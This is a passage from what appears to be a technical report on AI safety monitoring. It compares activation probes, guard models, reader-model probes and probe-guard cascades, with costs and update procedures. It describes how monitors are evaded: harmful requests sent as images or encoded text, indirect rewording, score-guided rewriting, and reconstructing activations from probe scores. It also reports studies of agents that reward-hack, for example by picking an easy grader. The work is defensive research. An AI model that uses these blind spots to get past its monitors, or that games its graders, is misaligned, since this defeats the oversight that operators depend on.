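If an operator passes only the user's text to a guard model that filters prompts, changes to the monitored model's template or system prompt affect probes but not the guard model's input. Rounding affects both kinds of detector, because guard models also run on GPUs. If rounding changes the monitored model's answer, a response filter and a probe both process different text.

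Long prompts affect some text-based detectors much more than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of long attacks, compared with 11% of short ones, while Flash and Pro missed a slightly smaller share of long attacks than of short ones. All three did worse on multi-turn attacks than on short ones. Text-based detectors can therefore also get worse when the input changes, and on long prompts a well-designed probe outperformed Flash Lite.

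Text classifiers can learn the same shortcuts as probes. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple word-frequency classifier on the tool outputs. It flagged 81% of harmless notices formatted like attacks when trained on the usual data, but only 4% when trained with the matched examples. On new applications, it caught 38% of successful attacks with its old threshold and 87% with one set on the new application's traffic, while the probe caught 82% with its old threshold. Thresholds for text-based detectors can therefore also depend on the application, though a modern guard model might do better than this simple classifier.

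Large language models have an advantage over probes on unfamiliar kinds of text. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious prompts did poorly on data unlike their training set because they had learned superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. The same kinds of model that were probed classified benign and malicious prompts very accurately when asked directly.

### What to record with a probe

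To reuse a probe, an operator needs *w* and *b*, any means and standard deviations that the probe uses to standardise activations, and a record of the conditions in which it worked.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | the exact weights, including any adapter or quantization |
| Layer | the layer number and whether the software reads the activation before or after that layer |
| Token position | which tokens the probe reads and how it combines their scores |
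| Template | the chat template, system prompt and format of tool calls and outputs |
| Precision | the number format, GPU type and range of batch sizes |
| Software version | the versions of the model library, serving software and kernels |
| Threshold | *T*, the intended false-positive rate, and whether that rate is per prompt, conversation or task |
| Calibration set | the benign prompts themselves, with their source, date and range of lengths |

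Gao proposes a similar record for agent monitors. The record also includes what the probe should detect, when the probe reads the activations relative to the agent's action, and the consequences of a false alarm.

The size of the calibration set limits how low a false-positive rate an operator can establish. By Gao's formula, an operator needs at least 59 independent benign cases to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 5%, and at least 299 for a rate of 1%. Ten steps from one agent task do not count as ten independent cases. With only that minimum number of cases, the operator has to set the threshold at the highest benign score, and the probe may then catch few attacks.

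The operator should also store the activations and scores of a few hundred reference prompts and rerun the prompts after any change to the serving system. In Khatri's tests, changing the batch size in bfloat16 typically moved prompt activations by about 1% of their length and changed very few verdicts. A much larger difference suggests that the template, layer, token position or weights have changed, so the operator can look for the cause before relying on the probe again.

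## Who can read a model's activations

Anyone who runs a model's weights can read its activations. Under Premise 5, only those with white-box access can run a probe, which excludes customers who use a closed model through an interface but not companies that host open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can protect its customers with its own probes, and could also run the customers' probes for them without giving them any activations.

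### Levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define three levels of access for outsiders who test a model:

- With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and sees the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning.
- With grey-box access, the evaluator also sees some internals, such as activations or the probabilities of possible next tokens.
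- With white-box access, the evaluator sees all activations and gradients (which show how a change in each weight would affect a training loss) and can fine-tune the model with any loss function.

A probe needs less than white-box access in this sense. Fitting or running one requires activations from a single layer, but not gradients or weights. Grey-box access is enough if it includes activations and not just token probabilities.

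### Who can run a probe

| Role | What it can read | Can it run a probe? | Can it fit or recheck one? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | weights and all activations | yes | yes | staff time |
| Cloud company hosting an open-weight model | weights and all activations | yes | yes | privacy terms with customers |
| Cloud company hosting a closed model | whatever the developer allows | with the developer's consent | with the developer's consent | contract |
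| Company running an open-weight model itself | weights and all activations | yes | yes | engineering and labels |
| Customer of a closed model's interface | text, sometimes token probabilities | no | no | provider's policy |
| Outside auditor | usually text only | with access to activations | while that access lasts | agreement with the developer |

The only technical barrier in the table is that a customer cannot compute a closed model's activations from its text, and a provider could remove that barrier by sending the activations. The other limits are contracts, policies and costs.

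Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators often get only black-box access and little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, while a much more capable release may call for grey-box access.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors receive secure access to model internals, in proportion to the scope of the audit, and that audit findings lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. An auditor who has confirmed a probe's false-positive rate would therefore need access again after each update.

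### Reading activations on open-weight models

Companies that host models usually run them with an inference engine, software that schedules requests and carries out the computation on GPUs. One such engine, vLLM, has had a built-in way to save activations since version 0.18.0. Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that the developers added this feature for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large model checks them. Some drafting models take the large model's activations as input, so vLLM already had code for moving activations. The host chooses which layers to save when starting the server, which then writes each request's activations to a file.

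These files are useful for fitting a probe or rechecking it after an update, but their size makes them less suitable for blocking requests as they arrive. For Qwen3-8B, the activations of 8,000 tokens at four layers take up 268 megabytes, too much to send back in the server's reply. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, the host also has to switch off chunked prefill, a feature that processes long prompts in pieces.

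A host can monitor live traffic by computing the probe's score inside the inference engine and discarding the activation. The usual tool is a hook, a function that runs each time a chosen layer finishes. Plug-ins such as *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) add hooks that capture or change a model's internal states.

A simple hook can slow the engine considerably. Engines save time by recording a sequence of GPU operations and replaying it, but ordinary Python hooks do not work with the recording. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) includes code that reads one layer of Llama-3.1-8B with such a hook and has to turn recording off. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) describes the same conflict and proposes hooks built from native operations of PyTorch, the library many of these models run on.

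One developer measured this slowdown for its monitoring tool, *ProbeX*. Turning recording off nearly tripled the time per output token in vLLM and raised it by 76% in SGLang, another engine. A probe that worked with recording on added almost no time. These are the developer's own figures, but they suggest that the slowdown comes from how the host reads the activations, not from the probe.

*ProbeX* also tests what a probe misses under prefix caching, where an engine stores its results for the opening of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way. A probe that reads activations only as the engine computes them will miss the reused tokens. The host could avoid this by storing the probe's scores along with the cached results.

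People can read activations from even very large open models. *vLLM-Lens* is a plug-in published on a UK government software account. Its developers used it to test three lie-detection probes on Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, and ran 371 samples in under five minutes on 16 GPUs. In a separate test on a 30-billion-parameter model, extracting activations from one layer made vLLM about 20% slower.

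### Probes run by companies that did not build the model

*Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs* (Li and Xue, 2026) shows how a company can monitor a model it did not develop. Li and Xue used labels from the guard model Qwen3Guard to train probes on an open-weight, 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled onto a Qwen model. The probes run inside vLLM and can score each token of an answer as the model generates it.

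This lets the operator stop an unsafe answer before most of it reaches the user. The guard model took about half a second to check a finished answer, while the probe took less than a millisecond per token. But Li and Xue found the probe less accurate than the guard models on human labels, and they present it as a low-compute substitute for a guard rather than a better one.

Probes are also in commercial use outside the companies that develop models. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. The probes read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the agent's main model. Llama serves as a reader model, a separate open-weight model run over the text only so that a probe can read its activations.

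Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, trained the probes on synthetic messages to avoid using customers' personal data. The best probe reached an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire prompted the same Llama model to find personal data. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases the detector catches. Language models with comparable accuracy cost 10 to 500 times as much to run.

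These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and a small fine-tuned text classifier found at least as much of the personal data. The case still shows that a company can deploy a probe without the model developer's help. It is weaker evidence about monitoring the main model, because the probe never reads that model's activations.

### Probes that developers run for their customers

Customers of closed models can benefit from probes they never see, such as Google's Gemini probes against cyber misuse. According to Li and Xue, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ also use a linear probe in production. The probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute.

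If a shop builds its assistant on a model with such a probe, the probe can detect when a user asks for help with a cyberattack. The shop cannot set the probe's threshold or choose what it detects. The probe detects violations of the developer's rules, so a shop that also wants to keep personal data out of its conversations needs another detector.

When a developer sells a closed model through another company's cloud, the activations exist only on the machines that run the model. A probe protects the cloud's customers only if the developer or the cloud company runs it on those machines. This is technically easy, since a linear probe for a model whose activation vectors have 4,096 entries takes only a few kilobytes. Whether either company runs one depends on the agreement between them, and customers cannot tell from the model's name.

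The developer of an open-weight model has no control over safeguards once someone else hosts the model. The developer can publish a probe with the weights, but the host decides whether to run it.

### Adapters that customers train

Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an interface. The customer supplies the training data, and the provider trains and hosts the result. Charnock and colleagues give GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service as an example. The customer cannot check how its adapter affects the provider's probe, so the provider has to. This check matters because Duan found that adapters often make a frozen probe worse at ranking prompts.

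Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tested whether one monitor can work across several adapters. They fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on mixtures of two datasets, one of ordinary instructions and one of examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits the rule for scoring its work instead of doing the task.

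Wilhelm and colleagues trained a monitor for each model on only two adapters, one with no reward-hacking data and one with only reward-hacking data. Each monitor breaks activations down with sparse autoencoders and then applies linear classifiers. They ran each monitor unchanged on four other adapters, with 5%, 10%, 50% and 90% reward-hacking data. The monitors had F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.95 against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers.

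This shows that a monitor can work on adapters it was not trained on, but the test was easier than what a provider would face. All four adapters mixed the same two datasets, whereas a customer might fine-tune a model on legal contracts or medical notes. Every new adapter was also trained on some reward-hacking data, so the experiment does not show how often the monitor would wrongly flag a harmless adapter. F1 can also make a monitor look better than it is when most answers are reward hacks. If 90% of an adapter's answers were reward hacks, a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.95.

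The same kind of score can also mean different things under different adapters. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) tested such scores in agents that could cheat on household tasks in a simulated environment, for example by choosing an easy grader. For Qwen, the adapter trained only on reward hacks had the highest average score, but the adapter trained on an equal mixture cheated much more often. A provider that used average scores to decide which adapter to investigate first would have picked the one that cheated less.

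Scores for individual steps also had limited use. The activation score predicted whether the agent's next action would be bad with an AUROC of 0.565. Adding the model's uncertainty and information about the agent's situation raised this to 0.667. For outright cheating, the activation score alone reached 0.769 and the added information did not improve AUROC, although the data included only 184 such actions.

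A provider could avoid some of the problem by also running each prompt through the original model, without the customer's adapter, and applying the probe there. The probe would then be applied to activations from the model it was trained on, but each prompt would have to be run twice. The probe would still miss anything harmful that only the adapted model does.

### Giving customers scores instead of activations

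A provider could return a probe's score with each answer and keep the activations on its own servers. A score takes a few bytes, so the size of the activations wouldn't matter. Charnock and colleagues propose something similar for evaluators, but not for ordinary customers. Their grey-box level lets evaluators see how a developer's safety filters respond to prompts and outputs.

The strongest argument against giving scores to customers is that an attacker could reword a harmful request repeatedly, keeping the version with the lowest score each time, until the request passes. A refusal alone gives the attacker much less guidance. Charnock and colleagues likewise warn that leaked knowledge of a classifier's weaknesses could help attackers. Evasion is less of a concern for a probe that helps a customer find personal data in its own users' messages, because the customer has no reason to evade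 it.

Customers could also supply probes for the provider to run, but a customer who chooses the weights can use the scores to reconstruct activations. If *w* is 1 in the first entry and 0 everywhere else, and *b* is 0, then the score is the first entry of *h*. If *h* has 4,096 entries, 4,096 such probes, one for each entry, reveal the whole vector. If the provider returns only flags, reconstruction is slower but still possible. By changing *T*, the customer can halve the possible range of an entry with each query, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size.

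Providers have commercial reasons to keep activations private. Charnock and colleagues note that access to activations and gradients makes a model easier to reverse-engineer, and that even token probabilities can reveal details such as its width. Activations could also help a competitor train a cheaper imitation through knowledge distillation, which vLLM lists among the uses of its extraction feature.

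Storing activations also creates a privacy risk. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) warns that activations may encode sensitive information from prompts and recommends strict access controls and limited retention.

A safer arrangement would have the customer send labelled prompts and the provider fit the probe. The provider would return only flags, and the customer would never choose *w* directly. After each update, the provider could refit the probe on the same prompts. Refitting would take little compute, but the provider would have to store customers' data, support many separate probes and test them at each release.

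Companies can sell access to a model's internals as a service. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes one such service, Goodfire's Ember, an interface that gave customers control over the internals of Llama models. But anyone can download those models, so Goodfire had no secret weights to protect.

Developers of closed models may find it easier to give this kind of access to auditors, because they can vet a few auditors much more thoroughly than thousands of customers. Charnock and colleagues suggest interfaces that let evaluators analyse activations while the weights stay on the developer's servers, backed by confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts.

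If a provider ran probes for its customers, they could test the probes after each update by sending their own labelled prompts and counting how many were flagged. This requires only black-box access, but customers would still depend on the provider to repair the probes.

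## What external detectors carry from one model to another

A guard model needs only prompts and answers, which a customer of a closed model can read even without access to its activations. A guard will therefore run with almost any new model. Its accuracy carries over better for prompts than for answers. The safety it adds often doesn't carry over, because that depends on what the new model would have answered without a guard. Premise 6, that guards avoid the problems that probes have because they need only text, doesn't distinguish between running on a new model, being as accurate there and adding as much safety.

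### One text interface for many models

A guard model has its own tokenizer and weights, so the operator's software only has to pass it a string. The monitored model's width and depth make no difference. One guard can therefore serve closed and open models at once.

Several companies publish guards of this kind. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) lists Llama Guard 4, Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian among recent examples, and gives 7 to 12 billion parameters as the typical size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which has a 120-billion-parameter version, judges text against a written policy, so an operator can change the rules by editing the policy.

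A guard that filters prompts gives the same prompt the same score, apart from rounding, whichever model answers it. Its false-positive rate also stays the same as long as users send the same kinds of prompts. A frozen probe's false-positive rate can change with the model, and in Shire and Kim's worst case it rose from 1% to 15%.

A guard that filters answers carries over less reliably, because a new model writes different answers. It may explain its reasoning at length, or refuse in a style that was not in the guard's training data. Indirect evidence suggests that such differences matter. Li and Xue gave their streaming probe an optional higher threshold for the start of an answer, to avoid false alarms on a model's written reasoning. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, note that moderators trained on complete answers do worse on unfinished ones. Neither observation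 shows how much accuracy a guard loses when the model behind it changes, so an operator has to test the guard on the new model's answers.

### Inputs that never reach the guard

Some models accept input that a text guard cannot receive. An agent, for instance, gets a formal definition of each tool it may call. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared detectors on 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, but could not run Meta's Prompt Guard 2 or Llama Guard on attacks hidden in tool results, because the guards' input formats have no place for tool definitions. An operator could paste the definitions in as ordinary text, but the guard's developer may never have tested it on such input.

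In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent a model 100 harmful requests as text, then as pictures of the same words.

| Guard | Blocked as text | Blocked as images |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (text only) | 100 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (text only) | 81 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (text and images) | 99 | 99 |

The two text guards also blocked none of the harmless images, because the software dropped every picture and passed the guards only a fixed sentence asking the model to answer the question in the image. The guards processed that sentence normally, so an operator who moves a text guard to a model that accepts images would see no error message. A guard that can read images avoids this problem.

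A text guard also has no access to the monitored model's internal states. Evidence is mixed on how much this limits detection. *AERIC* (2026) presents a monitor that reads a model's hidden states during generation to detect harm that the dialogue only implies. On both of the study's balanced test sets, the monitor had a higher AUROC than Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, a guard that checks text as it appears. But Li and Xue's probe was less accurate than two larger guards on ordinary harmful answers. Internal states may therefore help most when the harm is not explicit in the text.

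### What a guard adds to the model's own refusals

When a service refuses a harmful request, the refusal may come from either the guard or the model. Zhang and colleagues measured the guard's share by dividing the number of prompts it blocked by the total number of refusals. A blocked prompt gets a fixed message and never reaches the model, so they could count the blocks exactly, then count the model's own refusals among the remaining prompts. They tested WildGuard in front of two open models, with 100 prompts in each test.

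| What WildGuard reads | Blocked by the guard | Refused by the model | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed sentence, with the request in an image | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
| An encoded attack, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the encoded attack | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The encoded attacks disguise a request as code or a problem in formal logic. The setting in the last row cannot occur in deployment, because the evaluator gave the guard the text that the attacker had hidden. It still matters to anyone choosing a guard from published results, because WildGuard appeared to cut successful attacks by 38 to 59 percentage points in that setting, but by only 9 to 20 points when it read what the attacker had sent.

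A guard can account for a large share of the refusals and still prevent little harm, because the model might have refused the same requests anyway. In the image test, GuardReasoner-VL blocked 99 of 100 requests to Qwen3-VL-8B, but only 6% of those attacks succeeded without a guard, so it could lower the success rate by at most 6 percentage points. For Pixtral-12B, the same guard cut the success rate from 60% to 2%.

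*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured the same dependence using plain-text requests. Karne worded each of 647 harmful requests in three ways, from indirect to blunt, while keeping the intent the same. In one example, a blunt demand for a plan to rob an old woman becomes a question about how a character in a story might take financial advantage of a neighbour. A request counted as answered if the model complied in at least one of eight attempts. By this measure, Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones.

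The guards had the opposite pattern. With its threshold set to flag 1% of benign prompts, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt requests and 15% of the indirect ones. Karne then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. The prompts were the same, so the guards' scores did not change, but the usefulness of those scores did.

| Guard | Indirect requests flagged, of 647 | Flagged requests that Gemma would answer, of 340 | Flagged requests that Qwen would answer, of 482 |
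|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 97 | 14 | 45 |
| Qwen3Guard | 259 | 88 | 175 |
| WildGuard | 349 | 160 | 240 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 382 | 187 | 285 |

These counts are approximate because they come from Karne's rounded rates, and the last column also relies on the reported ratio between detection of refused and answered requests. A flag prevents an answer only if the model would have given one, so each guard prevents more answers on Qwen, the more compliant model, but also lets more through. Even gpt-oss-safeguard misses about 150 of the requests that Gemma would answer and about 200 of those that Qwen would.

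The guard's benchmark score is therefore a poor predictor of what the guard will add to a new model. An operator can measure this with black-box access by sending harmful test prompts to the new model several times and having a judge model label the answers.

Karne's results don't favor probes either. Two probes on Gemma's own activations caught only 21% and 22% of the indirect requests that Gemma would answer, fewer than three of the four guards caught. Karne's explanation is that models and monitors both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this on Qwen3Guard, Karne computed the average difference between its activations on blunt and indirect requests, then added that difference to its activations on other indirect requests without changing their text. The share it flagged of those that Gemma would answer rose from 26% to 100%. Adding a random vector of the same size made almost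 no difference. The test covers only one guard, but it suggests why a guard and a model from different developers can fail on the same prompts.

### The guard's own updates and thresholds

A guard model is a language model too, and its developer will update it. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard in several ways, each time resetting the threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate. For each version, the table shows how many of the answered indirect requests held out of training it caught, and how many harmless prompts in indirect wording it flagged.

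| Training data | Answered requests caught | Harmless indirect prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% |
| The same, plus safe prompts that resemble harmful ones | 4% | 0.0% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts, each in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% |

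A developer who wants fewer false alarms might naturally train a guard on safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. In this case, that training nearly disabled the guard, apparently because it learned to treat indirect phrasing as safe. An operator who runs one guard in front of ten models has to find such a fault only once, but the fault affects all ten models until then.

A supplier's threshold may also work poorly on the operator's traffic. Fomin ran two small text classifiers for prompt injection at their original settings. ProtectAI's caught 8% of indirect injections and flagged 4.2% of benign prompts, while Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of benign prompts. A general model prompted to act as a judge is just as sensitive to its instructions. Llama-3.1-8B caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections across four versions of its instructions, with false-positive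 rates from 1.4% to 18.9%.

### Probes on a reader model

An operator can also protect a closed model with a probe on a reader model, a smaller open model that processes the same text. Goodfire's detector at Rakuten works this way, and Fomin suggests doing this for closed models. The probe still depends on one model's activations, but the operator controls that model. Its weights and threshold stay valid through every update to the monitored model and change only when the operator changes the reader.

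Fomin's main probe is a logistic regression on the last-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the user's message. To simulate unfamiliar attacks, Fomin trained it on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUROC was 0.912, compared with 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. The next table gives detection rates in per cent, using the stricter of two thresholds for the probe.

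| Kind of input | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Llama-3.1-8B as judge | Probe on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7 | 97.4 | 85.8 | 64.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 28.9 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| Indirect injections | 37.3 | 27.4 | 7.1 | 53.1 |
| Attacks through tools | cannot run | cannot run | 21.5 | 91.5 |
| Attempts to extract secrets | 100.0 | 15.2 | 31.8 | 68.7 |
| Benign prompts flagged | 0.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

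The probe did far better than the judge on attacks through tools, although both use the same model. It is harder to compare the probe with the guards, because Meta trained Llama Guard for harmful conversation, where it has a large lead, while the probe's training data included other examples of most of these attacks. Prompt Guard 2 also raised far fewer false alarms than the probe. At its false positive rate of 3.7%, the probe would wrongly flag 37,000 of every million benign prompts, which is too many for a detector that blocks requests by itself.

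Detection performance depends heavily on the choice of reader. AUROC on unfamiliar datasets ranged from 0.829 with Qwen-3.5-2B to 0.920 with Gemma-3-27B. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks through tools, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of attacks, while the one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Even with Llama, moving the probe to a different token raised detection from 43% to 65% on one dataset and cut it from 71% to 29% on another. Changing the reader in effect creates a new detector, so the operator has to test it again.

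Using a reader also gives up the main advantage of a probe, which is that it reuses activations the monitored model has already computed. An 8-billion-parameter reader takes about as much computation to process a prompt as an 8-billion-parameter guard. Many probes can still share one pass of the reader, and the operator can train a new probe in minutes instead of fine-tuning a guard. But the activations come from the reader, so they contain no direct information about whether the monitored model is about to comply or has been fine-tuned to stop refusing.

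kNNGuard, which Abdelfattah and colleagues introduced in 2026, needs no training at all. Ronchetti describes how it works:

1. The operator runs 50 allowed and 50 forbidden example prompts through an open model, each with an instruction to classify the text, and stores the last token's activations at nine layers.
2. For each new prompt, the software finds the 13 stored examples with the most similar activations at each layer. The score is the share of these that are forbidden, with closer examples counting for more.
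3. It averages the layers' scores, giving more weight to layers where the two groups of examples lie further apart.
4. A small sentence encoder, a separate model that turns a text into one vector, goes through the same steps. The final score relies more on whichever of the two results is further from 0.5.

kNNGuard puts its own instruction before each prompt, so it needs a separate pass through a model even if the monitored model is open. The operator can therefore run that pass on any open model, and switching to another one only requires running the 100 examples again.

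The method is much weaker on long prompts. On Aegis 2.0, the part that reads activations averaged an AUROC of 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens and 0.554 on those above 1,000, across two readers with about 4 billion parameters. The stored examples were all short, and activations shift as prompts get longer. A second set of long examples raised the result on long prompts to 0.722, and scoring the activations at every 256th token raised it to 0.828. The sentence encoder reads only the first 256 tokens but still reached 0.785 with the short examples, because harmful content tends to run throughout these prompts. Shire and Kim's linear probes scored about 0.92 on the same dataset, with 4,000 training prompts and different models, so an operator with labels would probably do better to train a probe.

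### What portability costs

A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a guard model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations per token. A linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations have 8,192 numbers, performs about 16,000, or a millionth as many. McKenzie and colleagues likewise report that probes use six orders of magnitude less computation than language-model monitors of comparable accuracy.

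Larger probes save less computation. Li and Xue's probe has a hidden layer and about 4 million weights, so it needs about 8 million operations per token. They compared it with two 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard, one that reads the finished answer and one that reads it as it is generated. The comparison used 1,000 answers from BeaverTails, half of which human annotators had labeled unsafe.

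| Detector | F1 | Added memory | Added operations per request | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, default threshold | 0.50 | 8 MB | 0.6 billion | about 0.1 ms |
| Probe, threshold tuned to the task | 0.795 | 8 MB | 0.6 billion | about 0.1 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, finished answer | about 0.85 | 14–16 GB | 1.3–8.0 trillion | 450–600 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | about 0.85 | 14–16 GB | 1.3–8.0 trillion | 40–54 ms |

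At its default threshold the probe detected only 35% of the unsafe answers, and tuning raised this to 79%. Both guards ran at their default settings, so comparing them with the tuned probe somewhat favors the probe. The probe's shorter delay is a smaller advantage than it first appears, because text monitors can also stop an answer early. Li and colleagues' monitor reached an F1 score above 0.95, averaged over the two classes, after processing on average the first 18% of an answer.

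These comparisons are between a probe and a larger, more accurate guard, so they don't show how much of the guard's extra size is needed for portability and how much for accuracy. The two can be separated using the work of Cunningham and colleagues, who used about 70,000 prompts to train classifiers of several sizes to detect requests for help with biological weapons. They compared these classifiers with probes on the largest model in the same family.

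| Detector | Approximate computation, as a share of the monitored model's |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 0.1% |
| Smallest separate classifier | 0.6% |
| Next smallest | 2% |
| Medium | 9% |
| Large | 25% |

The best linear probes did about as well as the 2% classifier. An operator who would accept a probe's accuracy can therefore have a portable detector that uses about 2% of the monitored model's computation instead of 0.1%. The 25% classifier was clearly more accurate than the probes, so most of its computation improves accuracy and isn't needed for portability. Anthropic's researchers give a similar figure for a real pair of models, estimating that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku raises the cost of running Sonnet by about a quarter.

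Whether a probe matches a classifier depends on the probe's design. One that averaged over all tokens did worse than even the smallest classifier. The probes' costs are only illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential. None of the detectors was tested against attackers who knew about them.

A standard guard adds proportionally more computation when the model it protects is small. An 8-billion-parameter guard adds about 11% to the computation needed to read a prompt with a 70-billion-parameter model, but doubles it for an 8-billion-parameter model.

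### Cascades of probe and guard

An operator can get much of the guard's accuracy for little more than the probe's cost by running them in sequence. The probe scores every prompt, and only those above a low threshold go on to the guard, which makes the decision. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost as

cost = *c*₁ + *f* · *c*₂

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two stages and *f* is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. Harmful prompts are too rare to affect the total. If the probe costs 0.1% of the monitored model's computation, the guard costs 25%, and the probe passes on 5% of harmless prompts, the total is 0.1 + 0.05 × 25 = 1.35%. In their own tests, the second stage was a classifier as large as the monitored model, and a good first stage cut its cost by more than a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++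 use the same arrangement in production.

A cascade saves computation but doesn't make up for what either detector misses. A harmful prompt that gets past the probe never reaches the guard, so an attacker only has to evade the weaker detector. The alternative is to run both detectors on every prompt and block any that either one flags. Karne tried this with all 21 pairs of seven monitors, and no pair outperformed the best single monitor at the same total false-positive rate of 1%. In most pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than chance would predict.

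After an update to the monitored model, the operator has to recheck the probe but can leave a prompt guard as it is:

| Part | After an update to the monitored model | After an update to the guard or reader |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the monitored model | check error rates, reset *T* if needed, refit if the ranking is worse | nothing |
| Guard on prompts | measure again how much it adds | full test and new threshold |
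| Guard on answers | test on the new model's answers | full test and new threshold |
| Probe on a reader model | measure again how much it adds | refit, full test and new threshold |

What goes wrong depends on whether the probe's scores rise or fall. Suppose an update raises the share of harmless prompts scoring above *T* from 1% to 15%, as in Shire and Kim's worst case. Using the compute figures above, total monitoring computation rises from 0.35% to 3.85% of the monitored model's own, and the guard needs fifteen times its former capacity. Users may notice little, because the guard clears most of the false alarms.

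A downward shift is more dangerous. In the one update where Shire and Kim's probe failed open, its detection rate fell from 74% to 37%. If the guard catches 90% of the harmful prompts it receives, the cascade's detection rate falls from about 67% to 33%, even though the guard is unchanged.

The service already measures *f*, the share of prompts going to the guard, so the operator can use it as an early warning. A sudden change in either direction suggests that the update has moved the probe's scores, unless the traffic changed at the same time. Until the probe has a new threshold, the operator can send every prompt straight to the guard, which needs no adjustment. This temporarily raises the overhead to 25%.
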